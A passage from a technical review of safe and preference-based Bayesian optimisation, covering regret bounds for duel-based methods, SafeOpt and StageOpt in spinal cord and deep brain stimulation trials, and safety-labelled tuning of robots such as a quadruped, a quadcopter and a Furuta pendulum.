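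The rounds also reduce the effect of one-sided duels. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the most one-sided duel has $1/(p(1-p)) \approx 22{,}000$, compared with 4 for an even match. Earlier bounds included this worst case as a factor $\kappa$. MR-LPF removes weak settings early, so its later duels are close, and $\kappa$ drops out of the bound for long enough runs.

*A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses PF-TS, a method with no rounds. PF-TS draws two random functions from the pairwise model, finds the best setting under each and compares the two settings in a duel. This is close to KernelSelfSparring with two settings per round. Each random function for the difference splits into $\tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x')$, so the setting that maximises it is the same whichever reference setting PF-TS uses. The setting with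 the highest upper bound, however, can depend on the reference, as it did in an illustration with 200 random duels.

The table compares how the bounds grow, leaving out constants and logarithms. $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain for duels. The last column applies the bounds to two dials and the Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu = 1.2$ that Sui and colleagues used in their simulations. In that case, $\Gamma$ grows roughly like $T^{0.45}$.

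| Method | Bound on total regret | Growth for StageOpt's test kernel |
|---|---|---|
| POP-BO (Xu and colleagues) | $(\Gamma T)^{3/4}$ | $T^{1.09}$ |
| PF-TS (Lazzaro and colleagues) | $\Gamma\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{0.95}$ |
| MR-LPF (Kayal and colleagues) | $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ | $T^{0.73}$ |

For very smooth functions, $\Gamma$ hardly grows, so all three bounds are informative. Halving the bound on average regret then takes about 16 times as many duels with POP-BO and four times as many with the others. For the rougher test kernel, POP-BO's bound is useless and PF-TS's is nearly so. Xu and colleagues' theorem for Matérn kernels requires $\nu > 6$ with two dials.

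Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of duels needed to find a near-optimal setting is of the same order as the number of numerical readings needed. The two numbers grow at the same rate, but a duel can still be less useful than a reading. Lazzaro and colleagues tested this with recorded hydrogen yields for 63 catalysts, from which they simulated preferences. After equal numbers of trials, a search with numerical readings had markedly lower regret than every method that used duels. For the same budget, PF-TS did better only when a reading cost sufficiently more than a duel. The runs lasted up to 800 duels, more than 12 times the number of catalysts.

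The method with the best bound is not always the best choice for a short run. In Kayal and colleagues' tests, MR-LPF had lower average regret than an older method, MaxMinLCB. In Lazzaro and colleagues' tests on a function with many local peaks, MR-LPF had much higher total regret after 300 duels than PF-TS, which was about level with MaxMinLCB. MR-LPF explores heavily in its early rounds, so a short run includes the regret from that exploration but little of the later benefit.

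### Duels inside a certified set

Xu and colleagues leave safety-critical problems to future work. A direct way to add safety is to finish StageOpt's expansion stage, fix the certified set $S$, and run one of these methods as if $S$ were the entire set of settings.

With probability at least $1-\delta_1$, the safety intervals were correct throughout expansion, so every setting in $S$ is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta_2$, the preference method meets its regret bound relative to the best setting in $S$. By a union bound, safety and the regret bound both hold with probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$, even if the failures are related. None of these papers states this joint guarantee, but it follows from their theorems under certain conditions.

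Both settings in every duel must come from $S$. MR-LPF and PF-TS choose both settings from the set they are given, so giving them $S$ is enough. POP-BO also needs a certified setting as its first opponent, which can be the last setting tried in the expansion stage.

The preference method's assumptions still hold when we restrict $D$ to $S$, because leaving out settings can't increase the utility's RKHS norm, the information gain or the factor $\kappa$. The set $S$ depends on noisy safety readings, but this is not a problem if the answers in the second stage have fresh noise. The simplest way to ensure that is to discard the duels from the expansion stage, which wastes some answers.

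$S$ must stay fixed during the search, because adding a setting could change which is best and so invalidate the comparison in the regret bound. StageOpt's pseudocode for the optimisation stage doesn't update the certified set, although the text allows it to grow. If new readings certify more settings, the search can restart on the larger set, using a further share of the allowed failure probability.

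Under this arrangement, a bad preference model can't make a trial unsafe. If the link function is wrong or the utility's norm bound is too low, the patient may end up with a mediocre therapy, but every setting tried still comes from $S$. The search can therefore double the utility's norm bound whenever the observed answers look too unlikely, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

The guarantee's regret bound is far too weak for planning. Kayal and colleagues measure a setting's shortfall by how far the best setting's probability of beating it exceeds one half, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.5 and total regret over 100 duels can't exceed 50. With 625 certified settings, a norm bound of 1, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta_2 = 0.05$ and $\Gamma$ held at 10, their formula bounds that total at about 2,600. With the same values, it would take about 50 million duels to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.05.

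Using the same kind of theory to certify safety from duels against a reference would be just as impractical. Lazzaro and colleagues give an interval for utility differences that holds for all pairs at once and would apply equally to a safety function. With a norm bound of 1, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Gamma$ again held at 10, the interval extends about 35 standard deviations on each side. Showing that a setting one unit above the reference is safe would take about 12,000 duels between the two.

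All of these guarantees assume that the safety of a trial depends only on its own setting, which duels also make less plausible. A strong stimulation might leave a patient sensitive, so that the next one hurts even though it would have been comfortable on its own. The function $g(x)$ has no term for the previous setting, so the certificate for $x$ doesn't cover this case. Longer pauses between trials would reduce the risk, but the patient would then have to compare the new stimulation with an older memory.

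## Spinal cord and brain stimulation: safe search with patients

Of the three settings on a spinal cord stimulator, the pattern of active contacts is harder to choose than the frequency or the amplitude. Each contact can be a cathode, an anode or off, so 16 contacts allow up to 43 million patterns and 32 contacts about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, but a clinic can try only a few hundred with one patient.

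Unsafe settings can cause pain and set back rehabilitation. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can also trigger seizures or disturb movement and thinking. Patients differ in how much stimulation they tolerate, so a limit that suits one may be wrong for another.

A sensor can measure the force of a patient's grip, but not whether the patient finds the grip useful. Deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, also has effects that are hard to measure. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, tuned the stimulation frequency from measurements of rigidity and from patients' preferences. The patients preferred 70 to 110 Hz, about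 the lowest frequencies that suppressed rigidity almost fully. Their preferences also reflect outcomes that are harder to measure than rigidity.

### SafeOpt on recordings from rats

In their 2015 stimulation experiment with SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues used recordings from injured rats rather than patients, although the paper's introduction presents the experiment as an instance of helping patients with spinal cord injuries. The recordings covered 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations, each described by four numbers that gave the positions of its cathode and anode. The utility was the electrical activity that the stimulation triggered in the leg muscles.

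The same activity served as the safety function, so a configuration was unsafe if the muscles responded too weakly. The paper justifies this on the grounds that bad configurations do harm. But stimulation that is too strong can also do harm, and this test would have given a violent contraction a high score.

GP-UCB, which ignores safety, soon fell below the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations, and their average responses were similar and clearly better than GP-UCB's. The test was fairly easy, though, because runs of up to 300 trials had only 126 configurations to choose from, and the researchers had fitted the kernel to recordings of these stimulations beforehand. For a new patient, such recordings don't exist before the first trial.

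### Ten weeks with one patient

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt in gripping experiments with a person with tetraplegia. They report 564 trials over 10 weeks with a 32-channel electrode. The preference-based version of StageOpt chose the electrode pattern, which stayed fixed within each trial. The team searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

This division of labour limits what the trial shows about StageOpt's safety. Excessive amplitude is the most obvious way a stimulator can hurt someone, and an exhaustive search tries every value it is given. The narrow range, which the team chose without StageOpt, therefore protected the patient from excessive amplitudes.

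StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region between iterations 300 and 400. The utility of individual trials fluctuated, but a smooth curve fitted to them rose clearly above the physicians' best choice after about 400 iterations. If each iteration was one trial, expansion took more than half of the run, and the patient had to wait until then for better therapy than that choice.

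The study shows that a safe search over electrode patterns can work with a real patient for weeks and can find settings that look better than the experts' own. It also provides some evidence of safety, since none of the 564 trials produced an unsafe pattern. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 0.5% per trial, with 95% confidence. But they all came from one patient, and neighbouring patterns have similar effects, so the evidence is weaker than that.

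It's also unclear how much of this record is due to StageOpt, because the paper doesn't estimate how often an ordinary search would have chosen an unsafe pattern. If nearly all the patterns were harmless at these amplitudes, GP-UCB might not have chosen an unsafe one either. Nobody should run GP-UCB on a patient to find out, but the team could have got a rough estimate by simulating it on a safety model fitted to the trial's data.

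The comparison with the physicians has a different weakness, which is that the patient may have been recovering during the trial. If the iterations were evenly spaced, iteration 400 came at the start of the eighth week. By then the patient had practised gripping for seven weeks, and both practice and stimulation may have improved the grip. StageOpt models the response to a pattern as constant, which Sui and colleagues acknowledge means assuming that the patient doesn't improve. The paper shows the physicians' best choice as a constant line. If that choice was measured early in the trial, some of StageOpt's lead may come from recovery that would have improved the result of the physicians' pattern just as much.

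The paper also does not explain how a search based on comparisons produced the numerical utilities in its plot. They may be grip measurements, which would be an independent check on the preferences, or estimates from the preference model, in which case the lead over the physicians depends on that model being right.

A control arm would have helped with the recovery problem. In a crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments in random order, so gradual improvement doesn't systematically favour one of them. Roediger's *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location* reports a randomised crossover trial of an algorithm that works from the electrode's position. For StageOpt, it would have been enough to alternate the physicians' best pattern with StageOpt's at the end, without telling the patient which was which, and compare the grips.

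### A larger search with an optimistic safety test

A later spinal cord study, by Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, also had one patient, this time with paraplegia and a 16-contact electrode. The aim was to activate one leg muscle while leaving the others quiet. Sensors on the muscles gave a number for this, the selectivity index

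$$SI_i = \frac{\mu_i}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mu_j},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the normalised response of muscle $i$. A target muscle with a response of 0.8 scores 0.8 if all the others stay silent, but only 0.4 if two of them respond at 0.5 each. The patient and the therapists rated the safety of each stimulation.

The search began with 132 trials of settings typical of ordinary therapy. Another 504 trials followed over a month. The algorithm, HdSafeBO, chose 441 of these and the therapist chose the rest. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles, by between 0.10 and 0.38, and stayed the same for the eighth. Three of HdSafeBO's choices (0.7%) were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury.

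That is a good record for an algorithm whose safety test is the reverse of SafeOpt's. SafeOpt requires the lower end of the safety interval to meet the threshold. HdSafeBO requires only that the upper end does:

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x) \ge 0.$$

All of the paper's main experiments use $\beta = 2$, which lets a setting pass even if its predicted safety value is two standard deviations below the threshold. Such a setting has a 2.3% chance of being safe, so the paper's probabilistic safety guarantee ensures only that each trial is safe with a probability of at least 2.3%.

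So the low rate of unsafe trials must have had other causes. The team allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, and the model already had 132 readings when the search began. HdSafeBO also searches only in a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box shrinks after a series of failures, and an unsafe trial counts as a failure. Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

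Their simulations suggest that the safety test contributes little without such help. On random functions with 1,000 dials, 81% of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 or 78% for the other methods. With the safety threshold at −0.75, a randomly chosen setting would be safe about 77% of the time if the safety functions had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In that case, the other methods hardly beat chance, and HdSafeBO beat it by about 4 percentage points.

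Wei and colleagues chose the optimistic test because the strict one fails when there are many dials. SafeOpt needs a grid, and a grid with only ten values for each of 16 dials has $10^{16}$ settings. On a coarser grid, the points are so far apart that a reading at one cannot show that any other is safe. In the test with 1,000 dials, SafeOpt never got beyond its starting points.

HdSafeBO also changes how it represents a setting. For the patient, it converted the contact pattern and the current into a $52 \times 14$ pixel map of the electric field, which a neural network compressed to 16 numbers. That is hardly fewer than the original 17, but similar fields now get similar numbers, which isn't true of a list of contacts that are on or off.

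The network has to preserve distances, because the kernel depends on them. If the compression puts a harmless field next to a harmful one, the model will underestimate its uncertainty about the harmful one. In a check on 10,000 simulated settings, distances before and after compression had a correlation of 0.97, against 0.89 for an ordinary network of the same kind. The theory assumes exact preservation, which the network approximates closely but does not achieve.

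The researchers used the same approach to make a simulated hand with 55 muscles rotate a bottle and hold it upright. The controller had 3,575 parameters, which they reduced to 325 by grouping muscles that tend to act together. Safety depended on how fast a dropped bottle landed. None of the competing methods improved the controller when searching all 3,575 parameters. Some did with the reduced set, but they were less efficient than HdSafeBO and tested more unsafe controllers.

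### Deep brain stimulation with a cautious limit

Patients can rate side effects on a scale with fixed meanings, which gives a safe search a fixed reference point that comparisons lack. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses such ratings for people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and the patient rated side effects such as tingling, muscle spasms or trouble speaking from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

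The search covered only four contact configurations and amplitudes up to 5 volts in steps of 0.2. Frequency and pulse width stayed at the patient's usual values. The system added a side-effect penalty to the change in tremor, so a mild side effect cancelled one point of improvement on the watch's four-point scale, and a moderate one cancelled any possible improvement.

The researchers modelled safety separately for each configuration, starting from 1 volt. Only a severe side effect formally counted as a violation. They used the variant of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant. Because this variant expands the safe set more aggressively, they also capped each increase in the amplitude limit, based on the worst side effect so far with that configuration.

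| Worst side effect so far | Largest rise with a single contact | Largest rise with combined contacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V | 1.5 V |
| Mild | 0.5 V | 0 V |
| Moderate or severe | 0 V | 0 V |

Suppose a patient feels nothing at 1 volt on a single contact. The limit can then rise to 2 volts at most, even if the model predicts that 4 volts is safe. If the patient reports mild tingling at 2 volts, the next limit is at most 2.5 volts, and a moderate side effect at 2.4 volts stops the limit from rising further on that contact. This rule works even when the Gaussian process is badly wrong, provided that side effects give some warning before they become severe.

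Fifteen patients took part. In ten of them, a clinician set the maximum amplitudes and the system only searched for the best setting. In seven, including two of the ten, the system also had to find the limits itself. It needed $17.7 \pm 4.9$ settings in these seven, compared with $15.1 \pm 0.7$ with the clinician's limits. An earlier system that worked through a fixed grid needed about 25, though with different patients.

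The automated settings reduced tremor about as well as the patients' existing ones, which experts had worked out over earlier visits. Of the seven patients in the safe search, three preferred the automated setting, one preferred the old one and three had no preference. Each patient tried both settings, a comparison that StageOpt's trial didn't report, but patients and examiners knew which setting was active.

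Sarikhani and colleagues conclude that the system is safe. They tested about 18 settings in each of seven patients, some 124 trials in total, and even no failures in 124 independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.4%. The system also had a manual override and a rapid shut-off, so the patients didn't depend on the model alone.

Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-OPT*, also apply Bayesian optimisation with safety constraints to deep brain stimulation, to shorten a trial-and-error process that can take months. Tremor may be an unusually favourable case for such methods, because it responds quickly and visibly. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated treatments with smaller effects, which are the majority in neurology and psychiatry, and found that standard Bayesian optimisation did poorly. The model was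 too uncertain at the edges of the range, one of which is the maximum amplitude for a stimulator, so the search kept returning to the edges.

The search can succeed even when effects are small. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, an algorithm adjusted the stimulation amplitude for six rats according to their reaction times. In all six, it found a useful amplitude, close to the one from a systematic sweep.

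### When risk rises with dose

Sarikhani and colleagues built into the starting point of their safety models the assumption that side effects get worse as the amplitude rises. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, show how much such an assumption simplifies the problem. Let $s$ be the dose, from 0 to 1, and let $x$ stand for everything else, such as the electrode pattern. The risk $q(s,x)$ must stay at or below a limit $h$. Losalka and Scarlett assume that $q$ never falls as $s$ rises, and that a dose of zero is safe for every $x$.

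Under these assumptions, the search can't get stuck on one side of an unsafe stretch. If 3 volts is too much for a pattern, so is 4, which means no safe dose lies above an unsafe one. The search can also switch to any other pattern by starting it at zero and turning the dose up, without passing through the patterns in between. If the risk is also continuous, the search can reach every safe combination of dose and pattern.

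It also no longer needs expanders. For each $x$, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose at which the upper end of the risk interval just touches the limit:

$$\mu_{t-1}(s,x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(s,x) = h.$$

If the interval is above the limit at every dose, the candidate dose is zero. Among the candidates for all $x$, M-SafeUCB tries the one with the largest standard deviation. If the intervals are correct, that dose is safe, and so is every lower dose for the same $x$.

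The convergence argument becomes short. The true risk at a candidate lies inside an interval whose top is at $h$, so it is below the limit by at most the interval's width, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(s,x)$. M-SafeUCB always tries the candidate with the widest interval, so when that interval is narrow, the candidates for all other $x$ must be close to their limits too. After $T$ trials, the remaining error is of the order of

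$$B\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T\,(\gamma_T + \ln(1/\delta))}{T}}.$$

Unlike the conditions on $t^*$ for SafeOpt and StageOpt, this formula doesn't contain the number of reachable settings.

The benefit is smaller in practice. Losalka and Scarlett simulated a drug trial in which older patients tolerated less of the drug, with a toxicity of $1/(1+e^{-5da})$ for dose $d$ and rescaled age $a$, and a toxicity limit of 0.9. The highest safe dose is 0.44 at $a = 1$ and 0.22 at $a = 2$. M-SafeUCB found this boundary almost exactly without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt was also safe and about as accurate, but it took much more computing time and did worse when its Lipschitz constant was too low. The simulation is only a rough model of a drug, since the simulated toxicity is 0.5 at a dose of zero.

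The rule needs one setting that is always safer when lower. Amplitude is a good candidate, but electrode patterns have no such order. The assumption also covers only safety, and the benefit may peak at a moderate dose. Losalka and Scarlett suggest finding the safe boundary first and then running an ordinary optimiser within it, much as StageOpt does. In the gripping trial, the safe search would have included amplitude and started each new pattern near zero, instead of using a narrow range fixed in advance. The search could then have reached safe patterns that lie beyond unsafe ones, but more stimulations would have been too weak to help the grip.

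## Robots tuned by human judgement: safety labels and crash reports

A person watching a robot can judge whether a trial was safe and whether it was better than the last one. Patients in the tremor study also judged safety, by rating side effects on a scale with fixed meanings, but a smartwatch measured the benefit. Two systems for tuning robots rely on human judgement for both safety and preference. Users label every trial as safe or unsafe in Safety-Aware LineCoSpar and report crashes in CrashPBO. Neither system guarantees that every trial will be safe.

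### What a label adds to a comparison

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used Safety-Aware LineCoSpar to tune a four-legged robot. In each round the robot tries three settings. The user compares them for performance and labels each one for safety. The labels are ordinal, which means that the categories have an order: any safe setting counts as better than any unsafe one. A single utility function $f$ can then represent both performance and safety, with the safe settings at or above a threshold $h$. Users make mistakes, so the model treats a label as noisy:

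$$\Pr(\text{label "unsafe"} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((f(x)-h)/c\big)}.$$

The constant $c$ controls the amount of noise. A setting whose utility equals the threshold is equally likely to get either label, and labels become more reliable as the utility gets further from the threshold.

This formula contains the level of $f$, which cancels out of every comparison. In the earlier example, duels could not show whether the new setting was at 0.3 (safe) or −0.1 (unsafe). Labels can distinguish the two cases because, with $c = 0.2$, a person would label the new setting unsafe 18% of the time in the first and 62% in the second.

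Cosner and colleagues set $h$ to 0 in advance. Since the utility has no natural zero, this only fixes where the boundary lies on its scale, and the labels then show which settings fall on either side. But because the Gaussian process's prior mean is also zero, the model gives every setting an even chance of being unsafe before any feedback.

The idea comes from *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which used up to five categories instead of two. Dividing outcomes into $r$ categories requires $r-1$ thresholds, and each label can carry up to $\log_2 r$ bits of information. A label with four categories can therefore carry up to two bits, compared with one for a pairwise comparison.

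Li and colleagues expect safety labels to be noisier than preferences, because a consistent label requires the person to remember all the earlier trials, whereas a comparison involves only the last two. Labels therefore share some of the problems of numerical ratings. If a user gets used to a jerky robot and stops calling it unsafe, the user's safety threshold has moved, but the threshold in the model is still fixed.

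Using one function for both performance and safety causes another problem. If the user prefers a setting to one they have labelled safe, that preference counts as evidence in the model that the preferred setting is also safe. This is correct only if the user never prefers an unsafe setting to a safe one. A user who judges performance separately from safety might prefer a fast walk that nearly clips an obstacle to a slow one that stays clear. The "unsafe" label on the fast walk would then conflict with the preference, and the fitted function would be a compromise between the two.

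### Restricting the search to the estimated safe region

Safety-Aware LineCoSpar considers a setting only if

$$\mu(x) - 0.5\,\sigma(x) > h.$$

This test has the same form as the practical SafeOpt test, but its confidence factor is 0.5, where most implementations use 2 or 3. Under the model, a setting that only just passes has a 31% chance of being unsafe.

The low factor makes the search workable even though each trial gives so little information. Suppose the user labels the setting at $x = 0$ safe, using the earlier one-dial kernel with a length scale of 0.4 and a prior variance of 1. With $c = 0.2$ and the Laplace approximation, the model's mean there becomes 0.46 and its standard deviation 0.57. The lower bound is 0.17, so the setting passes, as do all settings within about 0.26 of it. With a factor of 2, the lower bound would be −0.68, and the user would have to label $x = 0$ safe 14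 times in a row before even that setting passed.

An untried setting far from every tried one fails the test, so the search tends to work outwards from settings the user has labelled safe, much as SafeOpt does. But the first three settings are random, whereas SafeOpt starts from a known safe seed, so any of the three may be unsafe. If the user labels all three unsafe, usually no setting will pass the test, and the published algorithm has no step for that case.

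LineCoSpar is named for how it handles many parameters. The robot's grid had 13,310 settings, so a full covariance table would have about 177 million entries. In each round, the algorithm instead draws a random line through the best setting so far and updates the model only for the settings near that line and those it has already tried. Several parameters can change at once along the line. The algorithm then removes the settings that fail the safety test, draws three random functions from the model, and tries the best remaining setting under each.

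Cosner and colleagues compared this with the original LineCoSpar, which has no safety test, in 50 runs on a synthetic utility function. The safety test reduced the number of unsafe trials and only slightly affected how quickly the search found the best setting. Stricter tests led to fewer unsafe trials. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on 50 random functions. With a factor of 0.45, their search predicted preferences within the acceptable region about as well as an unrestricted search did, and it predicted labels there slightly better because it wasted fewer trials elsewhere.

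They then tried their method with three non-disabled people walking in Atalante, a leg exoskeleton with 12 powered joints. The search covered 1,750 gaits that varied in step length, step duration and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. The lowest of the four categories, "very bad", meant that the user felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. For this trial the paper gives the safety rule with the opposite sign, $\mu + 0.45\sigma > h$, which lets a gait pass even if its modelled probability of being very bad is about 67%.

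Each person tried 30 gaits to train the model and 10 more to check its predictions. Most predicted labels were within one category of the person's answer. This is only weak evidence about safety, because the check left out every gait the model predicted would be very bad. The results therefore can't show how many of those gaits would have been acceptable. The intended users also have paralysed legs, and some have little feeling in them, so they might not notice a gait that strains a joint.

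### A four-legged robot between obstacles

Cosner and colleagues' robot, a Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles to a goal. It already had a safety filter, a program that changes the robot's walking commands when they would bring it too close to an obstacle. The filter, known as a control barrier function, tracks a margin $m$, roughly the distance left before a collision, and in its simplest form requires

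$$\frac{dm}{dt} \ge -\alpha m.$$

The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the robot walks straight at an obstacle at its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, the filter starts to slow it at a margin of 0.15 metres when $\alpha = 2$, but only at 0.06 metres when $\alpha = 5$. Three further parameters add caution. $\varphi$ allows for the robot not following its commands exactly, and $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the obstacles.

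The filter provably works if $a$ and $b$ are large enough, but the proof assumes the worst case throughout. With values calculated from the proof, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal. The researchers therefore abandoned those values and let a person tune all four parameters by giving preferences and safety labels.

The first 30 rounds (90 trials) took place in simulation, where the obstacles appeared 0.1 metres from their true positions. Seven rounds indoors and three on grass followed, for a total of 30 trials on the real robot. The user stopped each of these stages when satisfied with the result. The simulated search found a setting that took the robot between the obstacles, with only minor safety violations along the way, and the later stages adapted it to real cameras and terrain. The final setting had $\alpha = 5$, the least cautious value on the grid.

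Cosner and colleagues treat an unsafe trial as undesirable but not catastrophic, because the filter gives some protection at any positive setting. That is reasonable for a small robot at walking pace, but the protection is weaker than the theorem guarantees. The worst-case calculation gave $b = 0.485$, but the search range ended at 0.05, so no setting in it met the theorem's conditions. The user's preferred indoor setting had $b = 0$.

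The robot runs also had no comparison group. They show that a person can tune a four-parameter filter in an afternoon of trials, but the evidence that labels reduce unsafe trials comes from tests on the synthetic function.

### Crash reports as comparisons

Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, use the safety report more simply. Their method, CrashPBO, turns each crash report into comparisons and adds them to the data of an ordinary preference search. It has no threshold or safety test. The user decides what counts as a crash, which can be any unwanted behaviour the system can recover from. A crash may require a reset, but the user may also report a trial that ran smoothly and gave a very bad result.

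The rule is that every crashed setting loses to every successful one. Suppose that settings A and B both succeed and the user prefers A. A third setting, C, then crashes. CrashPBO records these results:

- A beats B, as the user reported.
- A beats C, because C crashed.
- B beats C, for the same reason, although nobody compared the two.

The third entry separates the crash from a decent trial that merely lost to A. A plain preference search that compares each new setting with the best so far would record only that A beat B and that A beat C. With a logit link, a prior variance of 1 and three unrelated settings, its estimates are 0.59 for A and −0.29 for both B and C. Adding the third entry changes the estimates to 0.59 for A, 0 for B and −0.59 for C.

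The estimate for C can fall further without another trial of C. If a new setting D succeeds but loses to A, CrashPBO also records that D beats C, and the estimate for C drops to −0.79. If another setting crashes, CrashPBO records that it loses to A, B and D, but doesn't compare it with C. The kernel carries these changes over to neighbouring settings, so the search becomes less likely to try anything similar to C.

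The number of added comparisons is the number of successes times the number of crashes. For example, 15 successes and 5 crashes produce 75 added comparisons, but only 14 real ones if each new success is compared with the best so far. The extra computing time hardly matters when each trial involves a robot. But the model treats the 75 added comparisons as independent observations, even though they all come from 20 yes-or-no reports, so it can become more certain about the crashed region than the evidence justifies.

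Converting crashes into comparisons also means the model cannot estimate the level at which crashes begin, as it could from labels. It learns only that C is worse than A, B and D. Before the first crash, the model has learned nothing about safety, and CrashPBO is the same as a plain preference search. Even after a crash, CrashPBO rules out no setting, and it may still try one near C if the model is uncertain enough about it. The first comparison must include at least one success, because the method cannot compare two crashes.

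### Tests with half the settings infeasible

Menn and colleagues built CrashPBO on a preference search called EUBO (expected utility of the best option), which picks the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected utility. They tested it on four standard functions of two to eight parameters and on random functions of one to eight parameters drawn from Gaussian processes. Each run started from a pair in which at least one setting did not crash, and had ten trials per parameter. A trial counted as a crash if its utility was below a threshold that made about half of the settings infeasible.

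The researchers tried three ways of choosing which setting to compare a new one against. They measured performance as the normalised utility reached by the end of the run.

| Opponent | Performance, EUBO | Performance, CrashPBO | Crash rate, EUBO | Crash rate, CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting so far | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Previous setting | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| None (two new settings) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

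Crash reports reduced the crash rate in every case. The gains in performance are small compared with the spread between tests (about 0.11 to 0.13), so the most cautious interpretation is that avoiding crashes did not reduce performance. The paper's headline figure, a 63% reduction in crashes, comes from the first row. For someone already using EUBO with two new settings per comparison, switching to CrashPBO with the best setting as the opponent would reduce the crash rate by less, from 0.18 to 0.11, or 39%.

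StageOpt uses the previous-setting design for duels, and that design did worst here on crashes. Comparing with the best setting takes more effort from the user, who has to remember that trial, watch a recording of it or run it again.

The tests are fairly easy because they define a crash as a trial with low utility. A search for high utility therefore moves away from crashes anyway, and even plain EUBO crashed less often than the 50% expected from random trials. In the quadrotor experiments with SafeOpt, the controllers that tracked best were close to the ones that crashed. That kind of problem might be harder for CrashPBO, because the smooth kernel would spread some of the penalty for a crash to the excellent settings nearby.

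### SafeOpt against random search

Menn and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on these functions, giving it numerical readings instead of comparisons. For functions with more than three parameters, they used a version that searches along lines. On the random functions, where its model was correct, SafeOpt rarely crashed but performed no better than random search. On the four standard functions, where the model was only approximate, it sometimes stayed in its starting region or failed to reach the good settings, and it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO.

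This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use SafeOpt with many parameters and few trials. A search that spends its trials certifying points near the seed as safe may run out before it finds a good one. The starting points probably made this worse. The tests guaranteed one feasible starting point, but if its value is barely above the threshold, SafeOpt can certify hardly any points around it.

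Random search is still not an equal alternative, because the performance score doesn't penalise crashes, and random search crashes in about half of its trials when half of the settings are infeasible. For a clinic, reaching the same final result with almost no crashes would be a large improvement.

SafeOpt ran with $\beta = 2$ in all of these tests. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that setting, so the low crash rate under a correct model doesn't test the theorem. With a larger $\beta$, SafeOpt would have expanded its safe set even more slowly.

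### Flips, swing-ups and a unicycle

The first robot was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, which had to perform a backflip. Three laboratory members each tuned two timing parameters over 15 flights, starting from the same settings. One ended with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one, so the search adapted to personal taste. Each had two or three crashes, mostly near the edges of the parameter range.

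A crashed flight took a median of 75 seconds, including the reset, and a successful one took 25. At those durations, reducing the crash rate from 0.30 to 0.11 would shorten a series of 100 flights from about 67 minutes to 51. Nobody flew the quadcopter with plain EUBO, so the actual time saved is unknown.

The second experiment did compare methods. It used a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven arm that rotates horizontally. The controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. The search tuned two swing-up gains and the angle at which a balancing controller takes over. Each method had 20 trials, first without and then with a 5-gram weight attached to the pendulum. The table gives the number of failed swing-ups.

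| | CrashPBO | EUBO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added weight | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Added weight | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

CrashPBO had the fewest failures both times, in line with the synthetic tests. But each entry comes from a single run. If two methods had the same failure rate and their trials were independent, a gap as large as 4 failures against 8 would still occur about 30% of the time. Chance also affected the starting trials, as one setting failed in the CrashPBO run but succeeded in the EUBO run.

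The user reported more crashes than there were failed swing-ups. Without the weight, the user reported eight crashes, for the four failed swing-ups and for four successful ones they considered too aggressive. Violent motion makes the arm hit its stops and wears out the equipment. The user could rule this out without writing down a limit on the angle, and CrashPBO's runs spent less time at large angles than the others.

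The third robot, the Mini Wheelbot, is a self-balancing unicycle that a person steers with a joystick. The search tuned four parameters, two for the joystick and two for the underlying controller. It ran 20 trials on a figure-of-eight course around cones and another 20 on a ramp. Users had trouble remembering the best ride, so the system let them repeat it. These repeats counted as trials, so each set of 20 included only 15 decisions. Users reported four crashes on the figure of eight, where the robot became unstable, and three on the ramp, where it turned too slowly.

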